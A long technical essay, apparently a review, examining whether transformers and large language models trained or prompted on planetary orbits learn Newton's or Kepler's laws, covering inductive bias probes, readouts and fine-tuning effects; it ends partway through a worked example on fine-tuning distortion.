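Vafa and colleagues also pretrained a new transformer on different data, 10 million two-body systems with each mass drawn uniformly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² solar masses. They made 10 passes over the data and left the other settings unchanged. Positions are relative to the two bodies' centre of mass.

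This solves the problem of the hidden mass in theory. The heavier body stays closer to the balance point, so the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from that point give the ratio of the masses through $m_1 r_1 = m_2 r_2$. The size and duration of the orbit give their sum. With distances in AU, times in years and masses in solar masses, Kepler's third law is

$$m_1 + m_2 = \frac{a^3}{T^2}$$

where $a$ is the semi-major axis of the relative orbit and $T$ is the time for one revolution. A learner with precise positions over a long enough time can solve the two equations for both masses.

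The researchers combined this with an easier version of their test for Newtonian state. In the original version, the model makes predictions on new trajectories. In the easier version, they fine-tuned the model on two random labelled points from each trajectory and then had it make predictions on the rest of that trajectory. They expected this to help the model predict quantities that stay constant along a trajectory, such as the masses.

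The curve was still poor, with points clustered away from the 45-degree line. A formula search on the retrained model's force predictions gave

$$F \propto \frac{m_1}{e^{r}}$$

The model failed even though the two masses could be inferred from the data and the fine-tuning included labels from every trajectory. This is strong evidence that hidden masses were not the only problem.

The masses may still have been hard to infer in practice, however, because such light bodies move slowly. If the ranges and intervals stayed the same, a typical pair 21 AU apart takes about 960 years to complete an orbit. A sequence of 1,000 observations covers 500 moments for two bodies, which is less than ten years at one-week intervals. Over that time, each body's path curves away from a straight line by only about a third of the width of a coordinate bin. A careful statistical fit to all 500 positions could still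 recover a rough total mass, but a network can predict the next bin very well without knowing the mass. The sequences with six-month intervals are much more informative, since they cover about a quarter of the orbit.

Vafa and colleagues call this formula nonsensical too, but it is considerably better than the other five. The force is correctly proportional to one of the masses and decreases with distance. However, the formula omits the other mass, although gravity depends on both masses in the same way, and the force falls much too steeply at long range. Its relative slope matches that of the inverse-square law at 2 AU, but between 2 and 10 AU it drops by a factor of about 3,000, while Newton's force drops by a factor of 25.

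The improvement might mean that the retrained model could infer part of the force once the masses affected the paths. But a single formula is weak evidence for that, and without a measure of fit we can't tell how closely the predictions follow the formula.

### The oracle's head start

The oracle's success shows that the labels were good enough and that the formula search can find Newton's law. But as in the test for Newtonian state, the oracle receives quantities that the transformer has to infer.

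For the simulated star systems, this inference is hard even where the information exists. A model can get the distance $r$ directly from the planet's position, but only if it has an accurate map of its coordinate bins. *From Kepler to Newton* examined the vectors that the original transformer had learned for its bins and found that a linear readout recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. The star's mass is harder to infer because the model has to find it from the curvature of the path. For a planet 21 AU from a star of 2.75 solar masses, the change in velocity from one week to the next shifts the planet by about 0.0001 AU, less than a hundredth of a bin, so the model has to combine observations over months or years to measure the curvature.

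A fairer oracle would start from the same rounded positions as the transformer. It could fit an ellipse to each sequence, calculate the distance and the star's mass from the fit, and use the same nearest-neighbour rule with the same labels. If this oracle still recovered Newton's law, the transformer's failure would be much stronger evidence that it lacks a Newtonian world model. The force experiments also lack an untrained transformer for comparison, so they can't show whether pretraining on orbits helped with forces.

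Accurate orbit prediction doesn't automatically produce a model that can use Newton's law. After training on 10 million solar systems, the transformer couldn't predict forces that reliably pointed towards the sun, and its force magnitudes showed no trace of $m_2/r^2$, even though this term can be inferred from the paths. Neural networks can recover the law when their design supplies more of the physics. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a graph network (a network that computes interactions between pairs of objects) with Newton's laws of motion built in on 30 years of real solar-system trajectories, then used symbolic regression to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it.

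## Language models given a few force values in the prompt

A language model can receive the labelled forces in its prompt instead of through fine-tuning. The dataset $D$ becomes a list of worked examples, the held-out inputs become blanks, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is whatever the model writes in the blank for input $x$. This requires no training, so testers can also probe commercial models whose weights they can't change. But the prompt also contains instructions and variable names, which can affect how the model extrapolates.

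In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the inductive bias probe on three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered the full probe too expensive. At the scale of their orbit experiment, it would take 200,000 predictions per model (2,000 for each of 100 datasets), while the small version took 2,250.

### Ten known forces and 440 blanks

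The researchers sampled five solar systems and gave each model a planet's position at 450 successive moments, along with the true size of the force on the planet at ten of those moments, chosen at random. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a physics expert and that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but they called the forces only "outcomes". The model could reason at any length. It then had to list a value for all 450 moments, including the ten it had been given.

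Vafa and colleagues describe most of the results as poor. They plot the predictions but give no error figures. Judging by the axes, some of the relative errors were small. In one system, all the true and predicted forces seem to lie between about 2.0 and 2.1 millionths, so even the worst prediction was off by only several percent.

The researchers then ran the same kind of formula search as for the fine-tuned transformer. With $m_1$ as the planet's mass and $m_2$ as the star's, it returned

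$$F \propto m_1 \ \text{ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro}, \qquad F \propto \frac{1}{m_2 - 0.50} \ \text{ for Claude Sonnet 4.}$$

These formulas are wrong, but much simpler than the nested sines from the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues suggest that they may be simpler because there were fewer systems.

That seems likely, because five systems supply only five pairs of masses, and many short formulas can roughly fit five points. In the formula for Claude, the force also decreases as the star's mass increases, when it should increase. If the stars' masses came from the usual range, the formula gives an infinite force at exactly the lowest mass in that range, which looks like an accident of the sample.

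The $m_1$ in the other two formulas is little evidence of the models' physics either. The ten labels already reflect the masses in each system, so a model that just repeated them would produce the same dependence on $m_1$. Only the way the force changes within a system has to come from the model, and none of the three formulas includes distance.

### The arithmetic in the sample prompt

The paper prints part of one prompt, which is enough to check how much the labels reveal. At position (−26.06, −7.01), in AU, the outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is

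$$r^2 = 26.06^2 + 7.01^2 \approx 728.3$$

Under an inverse-square law, the outcome times $r^2$ is the same everywhere on the orbit. Here it is about 0.0212. The last position is (−20.28, −15.66), where $r^2 \approx 656.5$, so the predicted force is

$$\frac{0.0212}{656.5} \approx 3.23 \times 10^{-5}$$

A model that recognised the outcomes as gravitational forces could fill in every blank this way from a single label.

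The labels give a model much less information about which law to use. Between the first and last moments, the planet moves through only about 23 degrees of its orbit, and its distance falls from 27.0 to 25.6 AU. The table compares the predictions of several power laws, all starting from the same label, at the last position and at half the labelled distance.

| Force proportional to | At the last position | Difference from inverse-square | At half the distance |
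|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ | −10% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| $1/r$ | 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ | −5% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| $1/r^{1.5}$ | 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ | −3% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| $1/r^2$ | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 11.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| $1/r^3$ | 3.40 × 10⁻⁵ | +5% | 23.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Labels that are close together hardly help distinguish the laws. The second label in the printed part of the prompt comes three moments after the first and gives an outcome of 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Fitting a power law to these two points gives a force proportional to $1/r^{15}$ because the coordinates are rounded. The printed coordinates all match the centres of the orbit model's bins, which are about 0.014 AU wide, while the planet's distance changes by less than 0.01 AU between the two labels. The true change in distance could even have the opposite sign.

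Ten random labels usually cover most of the arc, and the outcomes have many digits. With labels near both ends, a careful calculation would find the exponent to within a few hundredths. But a model could do well without the exponent, because joining the labelled points with straight lines would typically predict the forces in this system to well within 1%. Good predictions therefore wouldn't have shown that a model was using Newton's law. Poor predictions suggest that it had trouble filling in a smooth curve.

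### What a failure could mean

The training text of all three models included Newton's law, and they could surely have reproduced it if prompted, so missing information about the law is unlikely to explain the result.

A model might fail to recognise the outcomes as forces, because many quantities change along an orbit, including the planet's speed and potential energy. Some wrong guesses would still give the right numbers. For example, the intensity of sunlight also falls with the square of the distance.

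A model might also recognise the forces but fail at the arithmetic. For each blank, it had to square two coordinates and divide, then list 450 numbers, and the paper doesn't mention access to a calculator or code. In one of the fifteen plots, the axis goes down to zero, although the true forces are around 3 × 10⁻⁵. The example answer in the prompt has 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ at every moment, so the model may have copied this placeholder. The ten known values would have helped check for copying errors, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

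Small changes to the prompt would distinguish between these explanations. If the predictions improved when the tester told the model that the outcomes were forces, the problem was that the model hadn't recognized them. If the predictions improved when the model could submit a formula or a short program instead of 450 numbers, the problem was arithmetic or output length.

The experiment also lacks most of what makes an inductive bias probe informative, because it used only one function of the state, while the full method uses many, and didn't compare the models with an oracle. It does show that these three models, given this prompt, didn't reliably apply a law they knew.

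### Ambiguous examples as a measure of a model's prior

Ambiguous examples, which Warstadt and colleagues used for fine-tuning, can also go in a prompt to show which rule a model favours. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 this way. Each prompt had 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every text with label 1 might be a positive film review and every text with label 0 a negative restaurant review. The model then labelled 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

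Both the original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions were much more likely to use sentiment than features like length or punctuation. On tasks about pairs of sentences, the original tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning.

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less natural feature. Without any steering, the instruction-trained version followed that feature on 30.5% of the test texts. This rose to about 52% when some of the examples ruled out the other feature, to 55% when the labels were meaningful words instead of 0 and 1, and to 64% when each example came with an explanation. Meaningful labels therefore helped at least as much as examples that ruled out the other feature. If newer models behave similarly, calling the forces "outcomes" may have greatly affected the orbit results.

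A similar design would suit force laws. The tester could put all the labels on a short arc, where several laws fit almost equally well, and ask for a single number, the force at half the distance. The $1/r$, $1/r^2$ and $1/r^3$ laws predict two, four and eight times the labelled force there, so even a rough answer would show which law the model used.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover a model's whole prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to different hypotheses before it receives any data. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. Suppose the model answers like a Bayesian who samples a hypothesis $h$ given data $d$ with probability

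$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The influence of the starting age then fades, and the answers settle into the prior $p(h)$.

Zhu and Griffiths tested a prior from such chains by using it to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions about cause and effect. For causes that prevent an effect, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the correlation was only slightly higher than with the equal-likelihood prior, at 0.86 compared with 0.85.

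Their result for coin flips is harder to trust. GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in another 100, and the predicted proportion became the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 had a prior favoring completely biased coins. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model without such a prior can produce the same pattern. Suppose the model only scales up the count it receives, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. Chance moves the proportion up and down until a round comes out all heads or all tails, and the chain then stays there. A chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30% of the time.

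The remedy is to start the chains from different points. If the final distribution depends on where the chains began, it isn't the model's prior. In Cui and Yu's coin-flip tests, GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the starting point, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's settled around 50% heads regardless of starting point. GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every starting point, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so passing this check doesn't guarantee a sensible prior. On lifespans, every model they tested gave similar distributions from different starting ages.

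### Newer models and altered laws

Newer models have replaced all three from the force experiment, but no one seems to have published a repeat with them. *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes a single informal trial on a similar subject. Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of the sun and a Mars-like planet from an Earth-like one, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had considered a combination of two circles, which amounts to planets circling the sun, but it never reached ellipses. Panchekha says he might have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere, but his overall impression is that it is solvable and just beyond the current model.

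Researchers who want to rule out memorised answers usually change the physical laws. *NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 such tasks, including one altered law in which gravity is proportional to $1/r^{1.5}$ instead of $1/r^2$. On the arc in the sample prompt, the two laws differ by less than 3%, so a model could do well using either law.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of an imaginary world. The models had to work out its rules, write them in a usable form and predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in one based on Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in an invented world with four kinds of altered physics. There, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got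 the ratio wrong because they reverted to the standard equations.

This suggests that recent models have a strong bias towards real physics, even where it gives the wrong answer. The same bias would have helped in the 2025 force experiment. If the older models shared it, their failure more likely came from the unnamed outcomes or the arithmetic.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent of these altered-law tests in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They took 118 problems from current research, added new terms to published formulas, and let fourteen models query simulators that followed the altered laws. A model scored 50% if it found the published formula but none of the new terms, and 100% if it found the complete law. GPT-6 averaged 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 59% and GPT-5.5 58%. The models could run code and choose their own measurements, so these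 scores reflect a deliberate search for a law, while the force experiment tested what a model does with ten given examples.

In a second part, the models proposed formulas for real data, and Huang and colleagues scored each formula on how well it fit held-out data and whether it made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, with ties counted as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

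## Kepler instead of Newton: a different world model in the same predictions

A transformer that hasn't learned Newton's laws could still have a coherent model of the solar system, because Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn, Ganguli and Tolias (February 2026) argue that transformers can learn either description, depending on how much of the past trajectory they are given. The researchers changed the original orbit experiment by replacing the bins with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training positions, and varying the number of past positions available to the network.

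### Continuous coordinates instead of bins

Each bin in the original model starts training with its own random vector, so neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as distant ones. The network has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together. The linear readout's R² of 0.86 suggests that the network learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues passed a circular orbit through the readout, the circle broke up into four clouds of points.

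To find out what a good map of space requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which have only one coordinate. The quality of the map followed the formula

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. With 10,000 tokens, this gives an R² of about 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.87 for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. Longer vectors hardly helped once they had eight numbers.

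But the formula doesn't explain the original model. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a $1 - R^2$ of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues did find that progress slows with large datasets, in tests on up to 100 million tokens.

The readout probably also underestimates the original model's map. If all bins are weighted equally, an R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 AU. Yet the model's one-step predictions are typically off by only half a bin, or 0.007 AU, even though a planet 21 AU from its star moves about 80 bins in six months. The model must have learned much more about the order of the bins than a linear readout of their vectors can recover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be non-linear, but they still call its poor quality a "deal breaker" for world models, and they write in their conference abstract that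 learning any world model requires smoothness. The original model's accuracy is hard to reconcile with such a strong claim.

### Noise in the training positions

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because the position is already in the input. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason why bins still worked better in the original tests. When a model generates a long orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors grow. Bins limit this growth by rounding every prediction to a fixed set of values. Without this rounding, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

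To fix this, they added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the target exact, so the network learned to predict well from a slightly wrong history. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates predicted better than the best number of bins at every data size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which fits the earlier finding.

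The data for these tests are much simpler than the original solar-system data. Each sequence has one planet and a sun fixed at the origin, with $GM = 1$, where $M$ is the sun's mass. The semi-major axis ranges from 0.5 to 2 and the eccentricity from 0 to 0.8. Each sequence has 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart, which cover between 1.1 and 9 orbits. The whole ellipse is therefore in the input, which makes it far easier to fit than in the original data, where a sequence can cover less than 1% of an orbit.

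### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues then trained networks with different context lengths (the number of past positions a network can use) and fitted linear readouts to their activations. The Newtonian targets were the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian targets were the semi-major axis $a$, the semi-minor axis $b$ (half the ellipse's shortest diameter), and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach and whose length here equals the eccentricity. The researchers searched all layers and reported the best readout for each target.

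| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

As the context grew, the ellipse readouts improved steadily and the force readouts got worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a long context fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along it, while one with a short context calculates the force and uses it to predict the next position.

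There is a good reason why a short context should favour force. Let $\vec r(t)$ be the planet's position, $\vec v$ its velocity, $\vec a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between observations. For small $\Delta t$, the next and previous positions are approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx \vec r(t) + \vec v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12 \vec a\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \vec r(t-\Delta t) \approx \vec r(t) - \vec v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12 \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

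Adding the two equations removes the velocity:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a network can compute them from its two inputs by simple arithmetic. It then only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are too few to measure acceleration, so the network has to calculate it from the planet's distance to the sun. A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse, for example.

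The formula also helps explain why a network with a longer context predicts better. If each input position has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the straight-line part has an error of $\sqrt5\,\sigma$, or about 0.22 at the best noise level, while the acceleration term at distance 1 is only 0.04. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower error of a network with 100 positions to its ability to average out much of the noise.

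Two positions are enough only because every sun in these data has the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass varies by a factor of ten, so the same two positions can lead to different next positions. A third position would reveal the acceleration in principle, but with observations a week apart, acceleration shifts a typical planet by less than a hundredth of a bin. Shortening the original model's context to two or three positions would therefore probably have ruined its predictions.

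A researcher who didn't know the law would also have trouble choosing the right context. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion is second-order, so position and velocity determine what happens next. A researcher guided only by prediction error would have chosen the long context and got the Keplerian network.

### The same orbit in both descriptions

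Suppose a planet is at its closest approach to the sun, at distance 1, and moves at speed 1.2 at right angles to the line between them. With $GM = 1$, the force per unit mass is $1/r^2 = 1$. The same position and velocity also determine the ellipse:

$$\frac1a = \frac2r - \frac{v^2}{GM} = 2 - 1.44 = 0.56, \qquad a \approx 1.786$$

$$e = \frac{r v^2}{GM} - 1 = 0.44, \qquad b = a\sqrt{1-e^2} \approx 1.604$$

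The formula for $a$ holds anywhere on the orbit, while this one for the eccentricity $e$ holds only at the closest approach.

The calculation also works in reverse. The closest distance is $a(1-e) = 1$, and the first equation then gives $v^2 = 1.44$. At other points on the orbit, the calculation also needs the planet's place on the ellipse and its direction of travel. The two descriptions therefore contain the same information when $GM$ is known.

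They also agree on the next position. Put the planet at (1, 0), moving upwards. One time step of 0.2 earlier, it was at (0.980, −0.238). The force points towards the sun, so Newton's step gives

$$2\,(1,\,0) - (0.980,\,-0.238) + 0.04\,(-1,\,0) = (0.980,\,0.238)$$

Following the ellipse with Kepler's equation gives the same point to three decimal places. No test of this prediction could show which method a network had used.

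### Whether a Keplerian model should pass

The kind of test used for the walk and Othello only checks whether inputs share a state, so a perfect Keplerian model would pass it with $GM$ fixed.

The orbit version also depends on which states are close together, and the two descriptions differ on this. In the example above, the planet's farthest point is at distance 2.571, where its speed is 0.467 and the force is 0.151. These values are very different from those at the closest approach, but the ellipse is the same. Raising the speed at the closest approach from 1.2 to 1.3 hardly changes the Newtonian state, but it increases the semi-major axis from 1.79 to 3.23.

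A learner whose predictions depend mainly on the size and shape of the ellipse would give similar answers at the two ends of the orbit and different answers for the two speeds. Vafa and colleagues reported both errors in the original model, so their result is compatible with a coherent Keplerian model, but a model with no coherent description could make the same errors.

To distinguish a Keplerian transformer directly from one with no coherent description, the tester could create the small datasets from linear functions of the ellipse parameters and the planet's position on the ellipse, and give the oracle those parameters and that position. The Keplerian transformer should do well on this test and poorly on the Newtonian one, while the other should do poorly on both.

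The Keplerian transformer's poor Newtonian score is a fair measure of whether a few examples are enough to teach the model simple functions of position and velocity, but it is misleading about whether the model has enough information to work out the Newtonian state. The Keplerian and Newtonian descriptions contain the same information, but some tasks are easier to learn from one than from the other.

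So far, the Keplerian interpretation applies only to the new networks. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws? They learn Kepler's laws!* (2026), Liu presents it as a correction to the original finding, while admitting to skipping over the details of tokenization. But in the original model, Liu and colleagues examined only the bin vectors. They don't report looking for ellipse parameters in its activations, and they say its map of space was too poor for it to learn the laws properly.

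### What the readouts leave open

Vafa and colleagues tested the answers of a fine-tuned model, not its activations, so their study and *From Kepler to Newton* measured different things. The later paper nevertheless describes the original result as a failure to find gravity in the transformer's internal representations.

The network with 100 positions still linearly encodes 90% of the variation in force (an R² of 0.9), and the network with two positions linearly encodes about as much of the variation in the ellipse parameters. "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" therefore describe which quantities a network encodes more precisely, and each network also contains much of the other description.

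The force is easy to predict in these data because, with the sun at the origin and $GM = 1$, it depends only on the planet's current position, which is in the input. A network with two past positions turns just four numbers into many non-linear features. Even with random weights, some combination of those features might approximate the force fairly well. Liu and colleagues don't report readouts from an untrained network, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.999 comes from training.

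The averages may also hide where the readouts fail. The planet's distance from the sun ranges from 0.1 to 3.6, so the largest force is 100 and the smallest about 0.08. Observations close to the sun therefore weigh heavily in the R² for force, and errors on a few of them could lower the long-context network's score to 0.9. The formula for the next position also becomes inaccurate close to the sun. At distance 0.1, its acceleration term is 4, although the smallest orbits are only 1 unit long. A network that predicts such a close pass correctly must be doing something more complicated than multiplying the force by 0.04.

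A long context makes the ellipse parameters easier to find because every sequence starts at the planet's closest approach to the sun, a feature of the data that has little to do with Kepler. That first position is enough to give the direction of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector and the value of $a(1-e)$. A network with a context of 100 positions can always use it, while a network with a context of two loses it almost immediately. Starting each orbit at a random point would remove this advantage.

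To better test whether the short-context network uses the force, the researchers could change its activations along the force readout's directions, as Nanda and colleagues did to flip Othello discs. If the network uses the force, adding $\Delta F$ to it should move the predicted position by $0.04\,\Delta F$ in the same direction, except near close passes. If the prediction moved by some other amount, or not at all, the readout would have found information that the network doesn't use as a force.

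Results from other architectures are similarly hard to interpret. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a model trained on simulated positions and velocities developed internal frequencies that follow Kepler's third law almost perfectly (the fitted exponent is −1.4991, and the theoretical value is −1.5). But Newton's law implies the same relation between an orbit's size and frequency, so the match can't show whether the model relies on Kepler's description or Newton's.

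### Fine-tuning on forces with a long context

Nobody appears to have published an inductive bias probe, or any other adaptation test, of Liu and colleagues' networks. A natural test would compare how many force labels each of the two types of network needs. If force is easier to learn from Newton's description, the short-context network should need fewer.

The closest available evidence comes from different models. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and the long context but changed the pretraining. In one version, the transformer predicts the planet's motion relative to its star instead of its absolute position. Another version adds a temporal objective, in which a small extra network predicts how the transformer's activations for a planet change from one moment to the next, given how far the planet moves. This objective emphasises short-term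 change without removing the earlier history.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 25 force labels per orbit, for the solar system's eight planets at two sampling intervals, and tested it on 424 other points per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the forces point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Test | Ordinary next-token model | Relative positions and temporal objective |
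|---|---|---|
| Original orbits | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| Eccentricity changed to 0.45 | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star's mass doubled | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The changes helped, including on altered orbits without further fine-tuning. But an average cosine of 0.544 is still poor for a task that only requires pointing towards the sun. Each version's score also comes from a single pretraining run.

Better orbit predictions didn't guarantee better force predictions. A third version, which calculates each body's movement from its distance and motion relative to the other bodies, had the lowest error on ordinary orbits, at 0.063 AU². The version in the table had an error of 0.140 AU², but its predicted force directions were the most accurate on average of all nine versions that Christou and colleagues tested. This fits the idea that information about short-term change helps a model learn forces, but it doesn't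 test whether a short context has the same effect.

### Several world models for one task

Liu argues more broadly that world models aren't unique. People can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, perhaps by extending a familiar curve. If a network trains on only one task, several world models may work equally well, and there is no reason to expect the network to find the one in physics textbooks.

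In the July 2025 thread, before Liu's study appeared, Vafa accepted that Newton's laws add little for someone who cares only about orbits. On this view, accurate predictions are enough for one task, but a world model should help with many. Liu's argument shows why a transformer might reasonably learn Kepler's description, but it doesn't make that description as useful as Newton's laws for new problems.

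The two views are compatible, and they suggest that Liu and colleagues are too dismissive when they call the Keplerian network a "curve-fitter". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary mechanical neural network from Kepler's time. One version fits curves directly to Mars's changing position in the sky, while another derives those positions from a model of the orbit in space. Kepler's ellipse contains no forces, but it explains many observations with a few numbers, so it is already a considerable step beyond fitting each curve separately.

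In other cases, the data fit more than one law. Yuan and Jun Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare inverse-square gravity with a spring-like force proportional to distance. With suitable units, both produce the same circular orbit at distance 1, so even an endless, perfect recording of that orbit can't show which law produced it. An object released from rest at distance 2 has an initial acceleration of 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring law, so a short observation is enough to distinguish them.

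Kepler's and Newton's methods predict the same motion for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. To separate them, a test has to include motion that no single ellipse describes, such as that of a planet pulled by two stars or a spacecraft firing its engine. Newton's method can add the pulls of the two stars, while Kepler's has no rule for combining two ellipses.

The simplest such test for Liu and colleagues' networks would be to change a planet's velocity suddenly halfway through a sequence. Once the two latest positions both come after the change, a network that relies only on them should predict the new orbit correctly. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix points from two orbits, so its errors should last much longer. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they report no test of this kind.

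To get a model to learn Newton's laws, Liu suggests pretraining it on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, which can't be predicted by extending an ellipse. Liu also suggests restricting some of the transformer's attention heads (the parts that look up earlier tokens) to recent positions and letting the others use the full history. This could preserve the accuracy of a long context while making it easier for the network to calculate forces.

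## Reading forces from the frozen model: did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

The orbit model's force predictions came from fine-tuned copies, whose weights had changed. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (February 2026) argue that these changes destroyed the physics the test was meant to find. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The readout predicted the forces fairly well, while the fully fine-tuned model's predictions were almost unrelated to them.

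### One fixed readout for every system

A transformer processes its input in a stack of blocks, twelve in the original orbit model. Internò and colleagues take the 768 activations $h(t)$ that enter the tenth block and predict the force at the next time step:

$$\hat{s}(t+1) = W h(t) + b$$

They fit $W$ and $b$ by ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They use the same $W$ and $b$ at every moment and in every system. A readout with separate weights for each moment could follow the turning force by itself, so its success would reveal less about the activations. The researchers then test the readout on systems whose properties, such as the star's mass, fall outside the training range. The main text gives 50 such test sets, but an appendix table lists five.

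| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, frozen model | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Small neural network, frozen model | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Separate linear readout for each moment | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 0.05 |
| Linear readout, raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |

The low score for raw inputs shows that the force is easier to read from the transformer's activations than from the coordinates. A small neural network does no better overall than the linear readout, so the force is already close to linear in the activations at this depth. In earlier blocks, the small network does better. Without a readout from an untrained transformer, the table doesn't show how much of the 0.91 comes from pretraining.

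Internò and colleagues also derive a reason to expect a good readout from a good predictor:

$$\text{readout error} \le C_1\,\epsilon + C_2 K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's prediction error, $K$ measures how strongly the physical quantity curves as the state changes, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the spread of the states, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The derivation assumes a model that outputs a correction to the current position. The original transformer instead chooses among 7,000 bins, so the bound may not apply to it.

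If the bound applies, it weakens the readout as a test for Newton's laws, because any sufficiently accurate predictor will pass, apart from the curvature term, however it makes its predictions. A network that accurately continued Kepler's ellipses would satisfy the bound just as well as one that calculated forces.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

The explanation for the failed fine-tuning comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They consider a pretrained network that turns inputs into useful features, with a new output layer (the head) that starts with random weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts both parts at once. The features change only in the directions that the training inputs cover, but the head affects every input. The two parts can therefore end up matched on the training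 data but mismatched on other inputs.

A small example shows the effect. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network has one feature, $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature already equals the correct output. The network's output is the feature times a head weight $v$, so the right value is $v = 1$.

Suppose every training example has $x_2 = 0$. Gradient descent in very small steps then changes $v$ and $b_1$ until $v b_1 = 1$. It never changes $b_2$, and it keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ constant, so the starting value of $v$ determines the result.

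| Method | Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen feature | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Full fine-tuning | −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

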